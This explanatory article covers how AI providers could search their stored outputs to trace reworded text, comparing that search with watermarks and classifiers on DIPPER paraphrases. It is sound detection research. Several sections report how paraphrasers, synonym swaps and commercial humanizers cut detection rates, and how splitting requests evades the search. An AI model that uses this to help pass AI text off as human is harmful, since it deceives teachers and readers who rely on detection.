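# Searching AI providers' output logs to find the source of reworded text and ideas

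## What is an output-log search, and why was it proposed?

An output-log search checks whether a text derives from something that a particular company's AI model wrote earlier. The company keeps a copy of everything the model produces and, when someone brings in a doubtful text, searches the copies for the closest match. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* because most other ways of recognising AI text work badly once somebody rewords the text.

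Suppose a student asks a chatbot why supermarkets keep milk at the back of the shop. The chatbot answers that refrigerated lorries unload there, so the milk has only a short trip to the cooler. The popular theory is that shops want customers to walk past everything else first. A week later the student hands in an essay on shop design that makes the point about the lorries in her own words and adds a story about her uncle. Her teacher wonders whether the idea came from the chatbot.

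### The terms

The *provider* is the company that runs the chatbot on its own servers, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT. Its *output log* is the stored record of what the model wrote and when, often with the user's prompt. One entry might contain the student's question, the milk answer, and the time it was written, 16:12 on 3 March. The *candidate text* is the paragraph that the teacher submits to the search.

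Much depends on how the student turned the log entry into her paragraph. A *paraphrase* changes a passage's wording but keeps its content, roughly sentence by sentence: "Dairy goes at the rear because chilled trucks drop it off there, which keeps the journey to the fridge short." A *retelling* is a person's own account of something they read or heard, and it may shorten, reorder, add to or reframe the original. "My uncle swears they hide the milk so you'll buy biscuits on the way, but I think he's forgetting about the lorries" is a retelling of the same answer. It shares almost no words with that answer apart from "milk" and "lorries".

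To compare texts that use different words, a program needs to represent their meaning as numbers. An *embedding* is a list of numbers, usually hundreds of them, that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Cosine similarity* treats each list as an arrow and measures how closely two arrows point the same way. A score of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated. The formula is cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|). With made-up embeddings of two numbers each, (0.9, 0.1) for the milk answer and (0.8, 0.2) for its paraphrase, the similarity is 0.99. The similarity between the milk answer and a cake recipe at (0.1, 0.9) is 0.22. With the embedding model that Krishna and colleagues used, two translators' English versions of the same passage in a novel average 0.76, while random pairs of paragraphs from the same book score 0.09.

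*BM25* is an older, standard search formula that scores texts by the words they share, giving rare words more weight. A candidate text would score high if it shared "refrigerated" and "unload" with the milk answer, while sharing "the" and "shop" would add almost nothing to its score.

Whichever tool the provider uses, the result is a score, and somebody has to choose the *threshold* above which the search reports a match. With a threshold of 0.70, a candidate text that scores 0.74 is a match and one that scores 0.66 is not. The *detection rate* is the percentage of texts derived from the log for which the search reports a match, and the *false positive rate* is the percentage of texts not derived from the log for which it does so. Suppose a teacher submits 100 essays that students took from the chatbot and 100 that students wrote without it. If the search reports matches for 80 of the first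 group and 1 of the second, the detection rate is 80% and the false positive rate is 1%. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both rates, so a detection rate means little without the corresponding false positive rate.

The chance that a reported essay is borrowed depends on these two numbers and on the *base rate*, the share of submitted texts that derive from the log. If only 1 essay in 100 derives from the log, the search in this example will report 99 innocent essays and 80 borrowed ones for every 10,000 submitted.

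### What rewording does to other detectors

Most other detectors belong to one of two families. Classifiers, loosely defined, measure statistical traces in the wording. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) describes the simplest version, which counts words that turn up more often in AI text than in human text. DetectGPT (2023) relies on a language model's tendency to assign a higher probability to AI text than to slightly altered versions of it. Binoculars, a later program, compares the scores that two closely related models give to a text.

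A *watermark* is a statistical pattern that the provider puts into the model's word choices so that it can recognise the text later. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known scheme. At each step, a secret key splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the provider's software makes the model more likely to choose green words. Anyone with the key can later count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green, an ordinary text of 200 words has about 100 green ones. A watermarked text might have 150, which is about seven standard deviations above chance.

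Both kinds of signal depend on word choice, which rewording changes. A paraphrasing program without the key picks green words only about as often as chance, so replacing half the words in that text lowers the expected count from 150 to 125. Rewording also weakens classifiers. Shill and Nandi (2026) point out in *Attacking Only Half the Data* that AI text leans heavily on probable words, and replacing these with less likely synonyms removes the signal that many classifiers measure.

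Krishna and colleagues wanted to know how bad this could get, so they built a paraphraser called DIPPER. It is a model with 11 billion parameters that rewords whole paragraphs. They trained it on rival English translations of the same foreign novels and gave it two dials, one for how much of the vocabulary to change and one for how much to reorder. Then they had GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, write continuations of Wikipedia passages, each 300 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). They reworded each continuation once. These are the detection rates before and after, at a false positive rate of 1%:

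| Detector | Original text | Light rewording | Heavy rewording and reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100% | 97.1% | 57.2% |
| DetectGPT | 70.3% | 28.7% | 4.6% |
| OpenAI's classifier | 21.6% | 19.2% | 14.8% |
| GPTZero | 13.9% | 9.1% | 1.2% |

Even at the heaviest setting, 94.3% of the rewrites counted as keeping the meaning because they scored above 0.76, the typical score for two human translations of the same text. The watermark held up best. OpenAI's classifier performed poorly even before the text was reworded, and OpenAI withdrew it in July 2023.

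Those figures are now out of date, and DIPPER in particular is much less effective against the better classifiers. Shill and Nandi tested nine detectors at a 1% false positive rate and found that one pass of DIPPER lowered the detection rate of Binoculars from 74% to 68%, and that of Fast-DetectGPT, a successor to DetectGPT, from 69% to 59%. They attribute the small drops to a machine signature that the paraphraser itself leaves. A much simpler attack, replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms, lowered Binoculars' rate to 30%. Their texts date from 2024, so results might differ for newer models. Rewriting by the same model that wrote the text also has a limited effect. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, report that Binoculars caught 93.5% of text straight from a model and 83.0% after the model had rewritten it.

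Tools made for evasion weaken detectors far more. Several companies now sell "humanizers", programs that reword AI text to make it pass as human. Shportko and Verbitsky (2025), in *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, ran 201 AI texts through one of these, and Binoculars' F1 score fell from 0.75 to 0.55. The F1 score reflects both missed texts and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on AI rewrites of research abstracts. Pangram flagged more than 80% of the rewrites and GPTZero around 60%. After the rewrites were run through a humanizer called Undetectable AI, neither detector flagged more than 4%.

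*Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) reports how seven commercial detectors scored the output of 11 humanizers in October 2026. The average probability that the detectors gave to "human" ranged from 0.96 for the most successful humanizer to 0.13 for the least successful, undetectable-ai. This is presumably the same product that had done so well against Pangram and GPTZero. Perhaps the detector companies caught up with it, or perhaps the different texts and settings explain the gap. Wang and colleagues also ran their own test, with a free humanizer and a laxer false positive rate of 5%. Four standard detectors flagged between 5% and 20% of the humanized texts. Jev, a general-purpose decision model that was asked who had produced the text, flagged 57%, so it still missed more than two in five. Wang and colleagues set the threshold on the same human texts that they used in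 the test, which makes every detector look better than it should.

If anything, watermarks have held up worse against paraphrasing than they did in 2023. Luan and colleagues could detect their own watermark in 99.4% of intact 200-token texts, but in fewer than 10% after GPT-3.5 Turbo or the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna had paraphrased them. None of the other schemes they tried stayed reliably detectable either. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) presents a different watermark, and paraphrasing cut its detection rate to 34.9% on one model and 57.0% on another. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) found that paraphrasing erased 98% to 100% of the watermarks their detectors had first picked up. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the detectors missed at least 70% of the watermarked texts even before paraphrasing.

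It is too early to dismiss watermarks, because some may survive paraphrasing. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) describes a detector that reaches an AUC of 95.4% after one or two paraphrases. AUC, also called AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 50% is no better than chance. The 95.4% is a good result, but a detector with a high AUC can still miss many watermarked texts when its false positive rate has to stay at 1%. *SemField* (2026) proposes putting the watermark in the meaning of the text instead of its words, and tests it on rewrites that keep only a document's overall meaning.

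### The argument for a search

An output-log search depends on a text's content, which people who reword it usually want to keep. There is decent evidence that much of the content survives. In *WoE Wrote It?*, which tested one paraphraser, a text and its paraphrase had a similarity of 0.63, on a scale where unrelated texts score 0 and identical texts score 1. Two texts the model wrote for the same prompt scored only 0.13.

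Humanizers preserve details less consistently. The free humanizer that Wang and colleagues tested kept at least 97% of the numbers and names in texts from US federal agencies. The commercial tools, which were tested on different texts, did worse, changing or dropping between 2 and 13 of 56 numbers and up to 8 of 23 names. They changed phrases in quotation marks most often, and none kept more than 4 of 15 word for word.

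Krishna and colleagues' central claim is that a search doesn't need AI text to look different from human text. They made it in reply to a gloomy theorem from the same year by Sadasivan and colleagues, which Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) set out in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*. Let TV be the total variation distance between AI writing and human writing, which is 0 if the two have identical statistics and 1 if they never overlap. Then any detector that judges a text by its statistics alone obeys

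AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If models improve until TV is 0.1, the best possible detector has an AUROC of 0.595, barely better than guessing. Ghosal and colleagues also cover a counterargument, that longer texts or more samples from the same writer make detection possible again as long as the two distributions aren't identical. Krishna and colleagues' method instead looks a text up in a store of past outputs, so they call the quality of the AI's writing "irrelevant" to the method's accuracy. In their own first tests, it caught most of DIPPER's paraphrases.

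The reply is sound, though "irrelevant" is slightly too strong. The theorem concerns telling AI writing in general from human writing in general. A log search is narrower, since it only has to tell texts that derive from certain stored outputs from texts that don't. Those two groups can remain distinguishable however well the model writes, provided that people seldom arrive at the same content independently. When they do, the search can find a *coincidental match*, in which the candidate text and the stored output resemble each other but neither derives from the other. The search also requires the output to be in the log. That excludes text from an *open-weight model*, one whose files anyone can download and run, because its outputs aren't recorded in a central log.

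### Passage, idea and origin

The teacher's question about the milk essay could mean at least three things, and they can have different answers.

The student's paragraph came from the log if it is a copy or a reworded version of a stored output. The essay that mentions the uncle probably didn't come from the log, since the student wrote her own sentences.

In the story, the idea came from the log, since she learned about the lorries from the chatbot. But her classmate, whose father drives a dairy lorry, could write a very similar paragraph without ever having opened a chatbot.

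The AI did not originate the idea. People were arguing about milk and delivery lorries long before chatbots existed, and a model can learn that explanation from the human writing in its training data.

A model can also write the wording of a text whose ideas came from a person. Perrone and Romano separate the origin of a text's content from its "linguistic surface", meaning who or what produced the final wording, and give the example of a student who writes a draft and then has a model improve the prose. The polished version is an AI output, so it is in the provider's log. A search that matched the student's essay to it would correctly identify the source of the wording, but the ideas came from the draft she had typed into the prompt. Ordinary detectors have the same limitation. Karr and colleagues stress that the scores they measured reflect traces of a model in the wording, "not ownership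 of the ideas". Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of abstracts that a model had only been asked to improve.

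## How does the search work, step by step?

Krishna and colleagues propose that each time the model answers a request, the provider runs the answer through an *encoder*, a program that turns a text of any length into an embedding of fixed length, and adds the embedding to the log. When somebody submits a candidate text, the provider runs it through the same encoder, computes the cosine similarity between the new embedding and every embedding in the log, and uses only the highest score.

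Call the stored embeddings y₁ to y_N, the candidate's embedding c and the threshold T. Then

score = max over all i of (c · yᵢ) / (|c| |yᵢ|),

and the search reports a match if score > T.

Suppose the log has three entries and the candidate's embedding is (0.8, 0.6). All four embeddings in this example have length 1, so the division changes nothing:

| Stored embedding | Calculation | Similarity to candidate |
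|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 | 0.80 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.96 |
| (0, 1) | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 | 0.60 |

The score is 0.96. With a threshold of 0.9, the search reports a match with (0.6, 0.8).

An unaltered output gets the same embedding as its own log entry, so it scores 1 however large the log is. For reworded text, the provider has to find a good threshold by experiment. Krishna and colleagues ran human-written texts through the search and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceeded. They expect a formula for the chance of a false alarm to be harder to find than for watermarks, because the right threshold depends on the encoder, the log and the kind of text people submit.

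### Matching words or matching meaning

Krishna and colleagues tried the search with two tools, BM25 and P-SP. P-SP is an encoder, trained on a large collection of paraphrases, that averages the embeddings of a text's words and word pieces.

BM25 gives each shared word a weight of roughly ln(N/n), where N is the number of entries in the log and n is the number that contain the word. In a log of a million entries, a word found in 100 of them has a weight of 9.2, while a word found in half of them has a weight of 0.7. Each repetition of a word within an entry adds less to the score than the one before, and the formula corrects for length so that long entries don't rank higher merely because they contain more words.

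The total has no upper limit, which makes it awkward to compare with a threshold. A long candidate text can collect a much higher total than a short one that resembles its source just as closely. Krishna and colleagues therefore used BM25 only to pick the closest entry. They then scored that entry from 0 to 1 with a word-level version of the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × (shared words) / (words in candidate + words in entry).

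For example, the stored sentence "Refrigerated lorries unload milk behind shops" and the candidate "Chilled lorries unload milk behind supermarkets" have six words each and share four, so the score is 8/12, or 0.67. Rare words help BM25 find the entry, but in this final score "lorries" counts no more than "behind".

The two approaches have different weaknesses. BM25 treats "chilled" and "refrigerated" as different words. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, using a test called LIMIT. Its documents are short profiles of invented people, each listing fewer than 50 things the person likes, and its queries ask who likes one particular thing. BM25 came close to a perfect score. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in a small version of the profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses",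 BM25's performance fell by more than 89%, and that of Qwen3 Embedding, a modern encoder, fell by 38.9%.

In Krishna and colleagues' tests on DIPPER's rewrites, BM25 did better than P-SP, even though P-SP is an encoder trained on paraphrases. A plausible reason is that even the heaviest setting they used changes only about 60% of the words. In a passage of 300 tokens, that leaves many shared words, probably including names and technical terms that are hard to replace. A retelling such as the student's sentence about her uncle leaves BM25 almost no shared words to match. Krishna and colleagues note that the most effective search systems combine both kinds of score, and a provider could do the same.

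### How much can one embedding hold?

Weller and colleagues also proved a limit on what embeddings of a given length can do. Suppose a collection has n documents, and for every possible group of k documents there is some query that ranks exactly that group on top. Suppose also that each document in the group scores at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. If all the embeddings have length 1 and contain d numbers, then

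C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and therefore d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of different groups of k documents. The proof is short. Queries that return different groups must lie at least 2γ apart, so one can draw a ball of radius γ around each query without any two balls overlapping. All of these balls fit inside a single ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing the volumes gives the largest possible number of queries.

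With 100 billion documents and γ = 0.1, a search would need embeddings of at least 8,098 numbers to be able to return every possible group of 1,000 documents. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096. Some commentators consider this a serious problem for embedding search, and it may be one for complicated queries.

The limit hardly matters for an output-log search. The search needs only the closest entry, so k = 1, and the same formula gives a minimum of just 11 numbers per embedding. Real requirements are higher. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the embeddings directly, with no language involved, returning every pair from 100 documents took more than 18 numbers, while the formula gives 4. But ordinary encoders produce hundreds or thousands of numbers, which leaves a large margin. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) analyses the same kind of search and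 concludes that it doesn't need long embeddings to perform optimally.

The test results on LIMIT are more worrying than the theorem. The full version has 50,000 profiles and two right answers per query. Encoders struggled to get even 20% of the right answers into their top 100 results. On a version with only 46 profiles, the best encoder placed fewer than 60% of the right answers in the top two, although Weller and colleagues had shown that embeddings of 12 numbers are enough to solve it. So the embeddings were large enough to hold the information, but the encoders did not store it in a usable form.

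*Latent Terms* (2026) describes LIMIT as a task in which many irrelevant attributes "crowd out" the one that matters. Whether this happens in a log search depends on how much of the stored output reappears in the candidate text. If someone rewords a whole answer and submits all of it, nearly everything in one text has a counterpart in the other. An essay that borrows one point about milk lorries from a long answer about shop design is much more like LIMIT.

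### Why long texts need splitting

A simple model shows how quickly a borrowed passage disappears in a longer text. Suppose a share f of an essay comes from a stored output and the rest is unrelated. Let s be the embedding of the stored output and u the embedding of the unrelated material, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. If the essay's embedding is the weighted average f·s + (1 − f)·u, its similarity to the stored output is

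f / √(f² + (1 − f)²).

| Share of the essay that comes from the output | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.71 |
| 25% | 0.32 |
| 10% | 0.11 |

An essay that is half copied might still pass a threshold of 0.7, but one that is a quarter copied has no chance.

The model treats the encoder as a plain average weighted by length, which is close to how P-SP works but less accurate for other encoders. It also treats the borrowed part as an exact copy. If the student paraphrased it, and the paraphrase alone would score 0.76, every figure in the table shrinks by about a quarter. The model also assumes that the unrelated material is perpendicular to the source, which is seldom exactly true. If the two have a similarity of 0.09, like random paragraphs from one book, the score for an essay that is 10% copied rises from 0.11 to 0.20. This increase wouldn't help the teacher, because it comes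 from the material that the student didn't borrow.

Averaging is the easiest case to calculate, but the problem is general. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) points out that an encoder compresses a text of any length into a vector of the same fixed size, so a longer text loses more detail. A difference in length also lowers the word-overlap score. A 100-word paragraph copied exactly from a 500-word output has an F1 score of only 2 × 100 / 600, or 0.33.

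The usual remedy is to split both the candidate text and the stored outputs into overlapping chunks, so that a borrowed passage doesn't fall between two of them. For example, a 2,000-word essay with one copied passage of 200 words would score 0.11 when compared as a whole. Splitting the essay into 200-word chunks, with a new one starting every 100 words, gives 19 chunks. At least one chunk contains 150 words of the passage, wherever the passage begins. For that chunk, f is 0.75 in the simple model, and the similarity is 0.95.

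Chunks can't be very short, because many outputs resemble a short candidate by chance. Krishna and colleagues cut their paraphrases to different lengths and used BM25 to search for them in a log of 2 million entries. The search found fewer than a quarter of them at 20 tokens. The share it found rose steeply with length and began to level off at about 50 tokens, or two to three sentences.

Splitting also gives an innocent essay more opportunities for a false match. If each of the 19 chunks had a 1% chance of a false match and the chances were independent, the essay would have a 17% chance of at least one. The provider therefore has to set a stricter threshold for each chunk to keep the false positive rate acceptable for whole essays.

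A user can also defeat the search by requesting a long text in small pieces, each too short to match reliably. Krishna and colleagues suggest storing each output with its prompt. If the user pastes the earlier pieces into each new prompt so the model can continue, the log will contain the assembled text.

### Several embeddings for each text

Another way to preserve detail is to store many embeddings per text, typically one for each token. Search engineers call this *multi-vector* retrieval. For each embedding in the candidate, the program finds the most similar embedding in the stored output, and then it averages these best scores:

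S = (1/L) × Σ (best match in the output for each of the candidate's L embeddings).

Suppose a candidate has the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a stored output has (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The best matches are 0.8 and 1, so the score is 0.9.

This works well when the candidate is a small part of a long output. If somebody copies a quarter of an answer and submits only that part, every token has a match in the output and the score is close to 1, compared with 0.32 from the single-embedding model. It doesn't help when only a quarter of the candidate comes from the output and the rest matches nothing, because the average is then 0.25. In that case, the provider still has to split the candidate into chunks or look at the individual best matches before averaging them.

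*Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proves that multi-vector retrieval can have an enormous advantage on queries with m conditions, each of which a document can satisfy in several ways. To rank every right document above every wrong one, single embeddings must grow exponentially with m, while the total size of a multi-vector representation needs to grow only in proportion to about m⁶. In the paper's shopping test, which uses the same pattern with 50,000 products, multi-vector models did about twice as well as single-vector ones, even after training on the task. But the proof is little help in deciding whether a log search needs the more resource-intensive multi-vector method, because a teacher with a suspicious paragraph isn't looking for a document that satisfies lists of alternatives. The results on LIMIT seem more relevant, and multi-vector models scored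 far above single-vector ones there too.

### Training an encoder for the job

Neither P-SP nor BM25 was designed to search output logs, and Krishna and colleagues suspected that an encoder trained for the purpose would do better. They suggest *contrastive* training, which would adjust the encoder to move an output's embedding closer to those of its paraphrases and further from those of human-written continuations of the same prompt, which share its topic but not its source. A provider could cheaply make millions of pairs of outputs and paraphrases by paraphrasing its own log.

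It is less clear how well the training would carry over to new texts. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) reports that fine-tuned single-vector encoders generally learned the queries they were trained on but failed on unseen ones, while a fine-tuned multi-vector model found 99.8% of the right documents for unseen queries. When Weller and colleagues trained an encoder on LIMIT-style examples, the share of right answers in its top 10 rose from near zero to only 2.8% at best. But Agarwal and colleagues cite work in which task-specific training closed much of the gap on LIMIT.

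A provider's encoder may miss the way students reword things if it was trained on the output of a single paraphrasing program. *FAID* (2025) reports a related problem. It combines a contrastively trained encoder with a database of embeddings, which it uses to classify a text by its resemblance to labelled examples, not to find the text's source. Without the database, its classifier's performance fell by 15% to 30% on unseen data.

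### Searching a very large log

Krishna and colleagues compared each candidate with every entry, so search time grew in proportion to the log's size. Large search systems usually avoid this with an *approximate nearest-neighbour index*. In a common design, the program sorts the stored embeddings into clusters beforehand and records each cluster's centre. It compares a new candidate with the centres first, then only with the entries in the nearest clusters. If a billion entries form 30,000 clusters and the program searches the nearest 30, it makes about a million comparisons instead of a billion. FAISS, a free software library that Krishna and colleagues mention, provides indexes of this kind.

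Sometimes the closest entry is in a cluster that the program skipped. The score is then too low, and the search may miss a match. As long as the program calculates the final scores exactly, skipping clusters can't produce a match that an exact search wouldn't have found, because leaving out entries can't raise the highest score.

The provider can then apply a slower, more accurate method, called *re-ranking*, to the few entries that the index returns. A re-ranker usually processes the candidate and an entry together, rather than comparing embeddings that the encoder computed separately. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model from Google, all 46 profiles and all 1,000 queries of the small LIMIT test at once, and it answered every query correctly. No provider could run a model like that over billions of entries for each suspicious essay, but 100 entries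 are manageable. However, a re-ranker can't recover an entry that the first pass missed.

A more thorough first pass is slower. *LEMUR* (2026) describes a system that uses one embedding per text to pick candidates and many per text to re-rank them. With longer embeddings, the first pass found more of the right candidates, but the search took longer, which offset part of the benefit.

Filtering by date is simpler. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a teacher could limit the search to the days when students were working on an assignment. If the teacher set the milk essay on 2 March and collected it on 10 March, the search would cover nine days, about a fortieth of a year's log. It would run faster and turn up fewer unrelated outputs that happen to be similar. But it would miss a student who had asked the chatbot in February or reused an older sibling's essay.

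### What would it cost?

In 2023 Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's outputs would take up 5 terabytes (TB) a month, about as much as a portable hard disk holds. They assumed 2 billion visits a month and 500 tokens of output per visit, which makes 1 trillion tokens at 5 bytes each.

ChatGPT has grown a great deal since then. In July 2025 its 700 million weekly users were sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the number of weekly users at 1.2 billion. If they send messages at the same rate and each reply has 500 tokens, the sum is:

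- 1.2 billion users × 25.7 messages × 4.33 weeks ≈ 134 billion replies a month
- 134 billion replies × 500 tokens × 5 bytes ≈ 330 TB a month

That is about 67 times the 2023 estimate. Krishna and colleagues allowed 500 tokens for a whole visit, so assuming 500 for every reply may be too high. The assumed number of messages may be too low, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at first. If the average user now sends 50% more than in July 2025, the total is 500 TB.

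Other companies' software also sends requests to OpenAI's models, and this traffic is larger still. OpenAI said earlier in 2026 that it was processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute from these requests. Storing them all would take about 3,200 TB a month, although the token count probably includes the prompts, which are often much longer than the replies.

The embeddings can need more space than the text. An embedding of 1,024 numbers at 4 bytes each takes up about 4 kilobytes, while a 500-token reply takes up 2.5. For 134 billion replies, that adds 550 TB a month, or about 2,700 TB if the provider splits each reply into five chunks. Storing each number in 1 byte instead of 4 would cut these figures by three quarters, with some loss of precision. Shorter embeddings also save space, and *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) gives formulas for predicting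 retrieval quality from embedding length. Multi-vector search would need about 17,000 TB for a month of replies, assuming 128 numbers per token at 2 bytes each.

Even that is feasible for a large technology company. Krishna and colleagues cite a size of more than 100,000 TB for Google's search index.

Krishna and colleagues estimated that each search would take 130 seconds. They measured 1 second for a search through 15 million entries on a 14-core processor, similar to the one in a MacBook Pro, and scaled this up to 2 billion entries. At that rate, searching 134 billion replies would take two and a half hours per chunk, or almost two days for the 19 chunks of a 2,000-word essay. A provider would use more hardware than a laptop, and a thousand such machines working in parallel would need about 9 seconds per chunk. An approximate index or a date filter would shorten that considerably. For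 comparison, they estimated that ChatGPT itself took about 10 seconds to write a response, possibly on a server with eight high-end graphics processors.

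## How well does it find text reworded by a machine?

In their main test, Krishna and colleagues used BM25 to search for heavily reworded machine answers and found 96% to 98% of them in a small store, at a false positive rate of 1%. They took 3,000 questions, each with a human-written answer, from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-2 XL, the larger open-weight model OPT-13B, and GPT-3.5 also answered every question in about 300 tokens, and DIPPER then reworded these machine answers.

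Krishna and colleagues searched for each reworded answer in three stores. The smallest contained the 3,000 answers by the model that had written the original. Another pooled the answers of all three models, which made 9,000. The largest combined the model's own 3,000 answers with about 43,000 ChatGPT replies that users had shared online. These are the detection rates for DIPPER's heaviest setting, which changes about 60% of the words and also reorders the text:

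| Store | Search tool | GPT-2 XL | OPT-13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 answers | BM25 | 97.8% | 97.3% | 96.2% |
| 3,000 answers | P-SP | 87.7% | 85.3% | 85.1% |
| 9,000 answers | BM25 | 95.2% | 94.4% | 96.0% |
| 9,000 answers | P-SP | 75.4% | 76.4% | 84.6% |
| 46,000 answers | BM25 | 97.5% | 97.3% | 95.5% |
| 46,000 answers | P-SP | 84.8% | 84.7% | 84.9% |

The other detectors caught far fewer of the same rewordings. Watermarking caught 56% for GPT-2 XL and 51% for OPT-13B, and there was no watermarked version of GPT-3.5 to test. OpenAI's classifier caught between 22% and 38%, depending on the model, and DetectGPT caught at most 8%.

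The test was fairly strict in one respect, because Krishna and colleagues set the threshold with the human answers to the same 3,000 questions. Those answers covered the same subjects as the stored texts, so a search that only recognised the topic would have failed.

Detection was harder in the pooled store than in the largest one, although the pooled store was a fifth of the size. Adding 43,000 replies, mostly to other questions, lowered P-SP's detection rate for GPT-2 XL by 3 points, while adding 6,000 answers to the same questions lowered it by 12. When a store contains three machine answers to a question, a person's answer to that question has three chances to resemble one of them, which raises the threshold. So the number of stored outputs on the candidate's subject seems to matter more than the total.

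When DIPPER changed only the vocabulary, P-SP found about 95% of the rewordings in the smallest store, compared with 85% to 88% when DIPPER also reordered the text. Neither P-SP nor BM25 takes account of word order, so reordering alone shouldn't affect them. DIPPER probably changes or drops more of the content when it has to do both.

### Why shared words worked better than embeddings

A formula for counting shared words beat P-SP, an encoder trained on paraphrases, partly because P-SP also gives fairly high scores to texts that are merely about the same topic. Random paragraphs from one book score only 0.09, but that is an easy comparison. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) compared a model's continuations of web texts with what people had written next, and the average P-SP score was just under 0.50. A person and a machine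 explaining why boats are white will both mention sunlight, heat and paint. To keep false positives at 1%, the threshold has to be above the scores of nearly all such pairs, so some true rewordings fall below it.

BM25 gives rare words more weight, and DIPPER leaves many of them unchanged. In one of Krishna and colleagues' examples, DIPPER reworded a passage about an air crash in Zimbabwe with the vocabulary dial at 60%. The new version still contains the name of the aircraft (the *Hunyani*), the time of the crash (17:14) and the full name of the aviation authority. When BM25 looks for the closest entry in a store of 3,000, a name that appears in only one entry counts as much as eleven words that each appear in half of them.

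The design of the test also favours word matching. DIPPER's vocabulary dial is based on the F1 score for shared words, and Krishna and colleagues compare that same score with the threshold after BM25 has picked an entry. If DIPPER follows the dial exactly, a rewording at the 60% setting scores about 0.4 against its source, so the search only has to distinguish 0.4 from the scores of innocent answers. Krishna and colleagues didn't test a paraphraser that kept the meaning but cut the overlap to 0.2, which would be a much harder test.

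DIPPER's rewordings weren't always faithful either. Three English teachers and editors compared 60 of them with the originals. At the 60% setting without reordering, 70% of their ratings were "nearly equivalent" or better, compared with 95% at the 20% setting. In one case, the original described the stairway of a Mexican pyramid being moved and later returned, but DIPPER's version had the whole pyramid being moved. That mistake shouldn't prevent a match, which would be correct because the passage does derive from the stored output. In another case, DIPPER replaced several of a video game character's powers with invented ones. Errors of that kind remove the rare words that BM25 relies on. Commercial humanizers might cause the same problem, since some also change or drop names.

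### Continuations of Wikipedia articles

Krishna and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different task, and there the search did much worse on the best of the three models. Each model received two sentences from a Wikipedia article and wrote the next 300 tokens. The human text was the article's real continuation. At the heaviest setting the detection rates were:

| Store | Search tool | GPT-2 XL | OPT-13B | GPT-3.5 |
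|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 continuations | BM25 | 98.0% | 95.3% | 37.4% |
| 3,000 continuations | P-SP | 81.5% | 77.7% | 49.5% |
| 9,000 continuations | BM25 | 78.7% | 79.1% | 37.4% |
| 9,000 continuations | P-SP | 63.2% | 65.6% | 45.6% |

The search missed at least half of GPT-3.5's reworded continuations, compared with the 96% it caught for answers to questions. It still did better than OpenAI's classifier, which caught 16% of the continuations. P-SP beat BM25 on this text, so matching words, as BM25 does, isn't always better.

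The paper's main discussion leaves this result out, but the numbers suggest an explanation. GPT-3.5 probably knew more about the articles' subjects, so its continuations shared more names and phrases with the real ones. The real continuations are the innocent texts in this test, so the more they resemble stored outputs, the higher the threshold has to be. The results from the pooled store fit this explanation. Adding the other two models' outputs did not change BM25's rate for GPT-3.5, but the rate for GPT-2 XL fell by 19 points once the store also held GPT-3.5's outputs.

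A higher threshold can't fully explain why GPT-3.5's rewordings were found far less often, because the gap remained in the pooled store, where the threshold should be roughly the same for all three models. DIPPER seems to have changed GPT-3.5's text more. By the P-SP measure, 88.4% of the GPT-3.5 rewordings kept the meaning of the original, compared with 94.3% for GPT-2 XL.

If the first cause is real, searches on factual subjects will work less well as models retain more of what people have written, because more of their outputs will resemble human text and the provider will have to raise the threshold. The effect may be much smaller for open-ended answers, where detection was hardly more difficult for GPT-3.5 than for the weaker models.

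### Short texts and partial copying

All these results are for passages of up to 300 tokens, and the search needs at least about 50 to work well, because shorter fragments can more easily match unrelated outputs by chance. If a rewording keeps 40% of the words, a 20-token fragment shares roughly eight words with its source, including some like "the" and "of". Krishna and colleagues ran their length test on a store of 2 million outputs, where plenty of unrelated entries would share as many. A 50-token fragment shares about 20 words with its source, and that many words are much less likely to match by chance.

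People also copy parts of an answer, which Krishna and colleagues tested in a small preliminary experiment. They again used BM25 and 2 million stored outputs, this time in the style of old books. The search found 98.2% of complete rewordings, but only about 70% when the candidate text was half of a rewording and 56.1% when it joined material from two reworded outputs.

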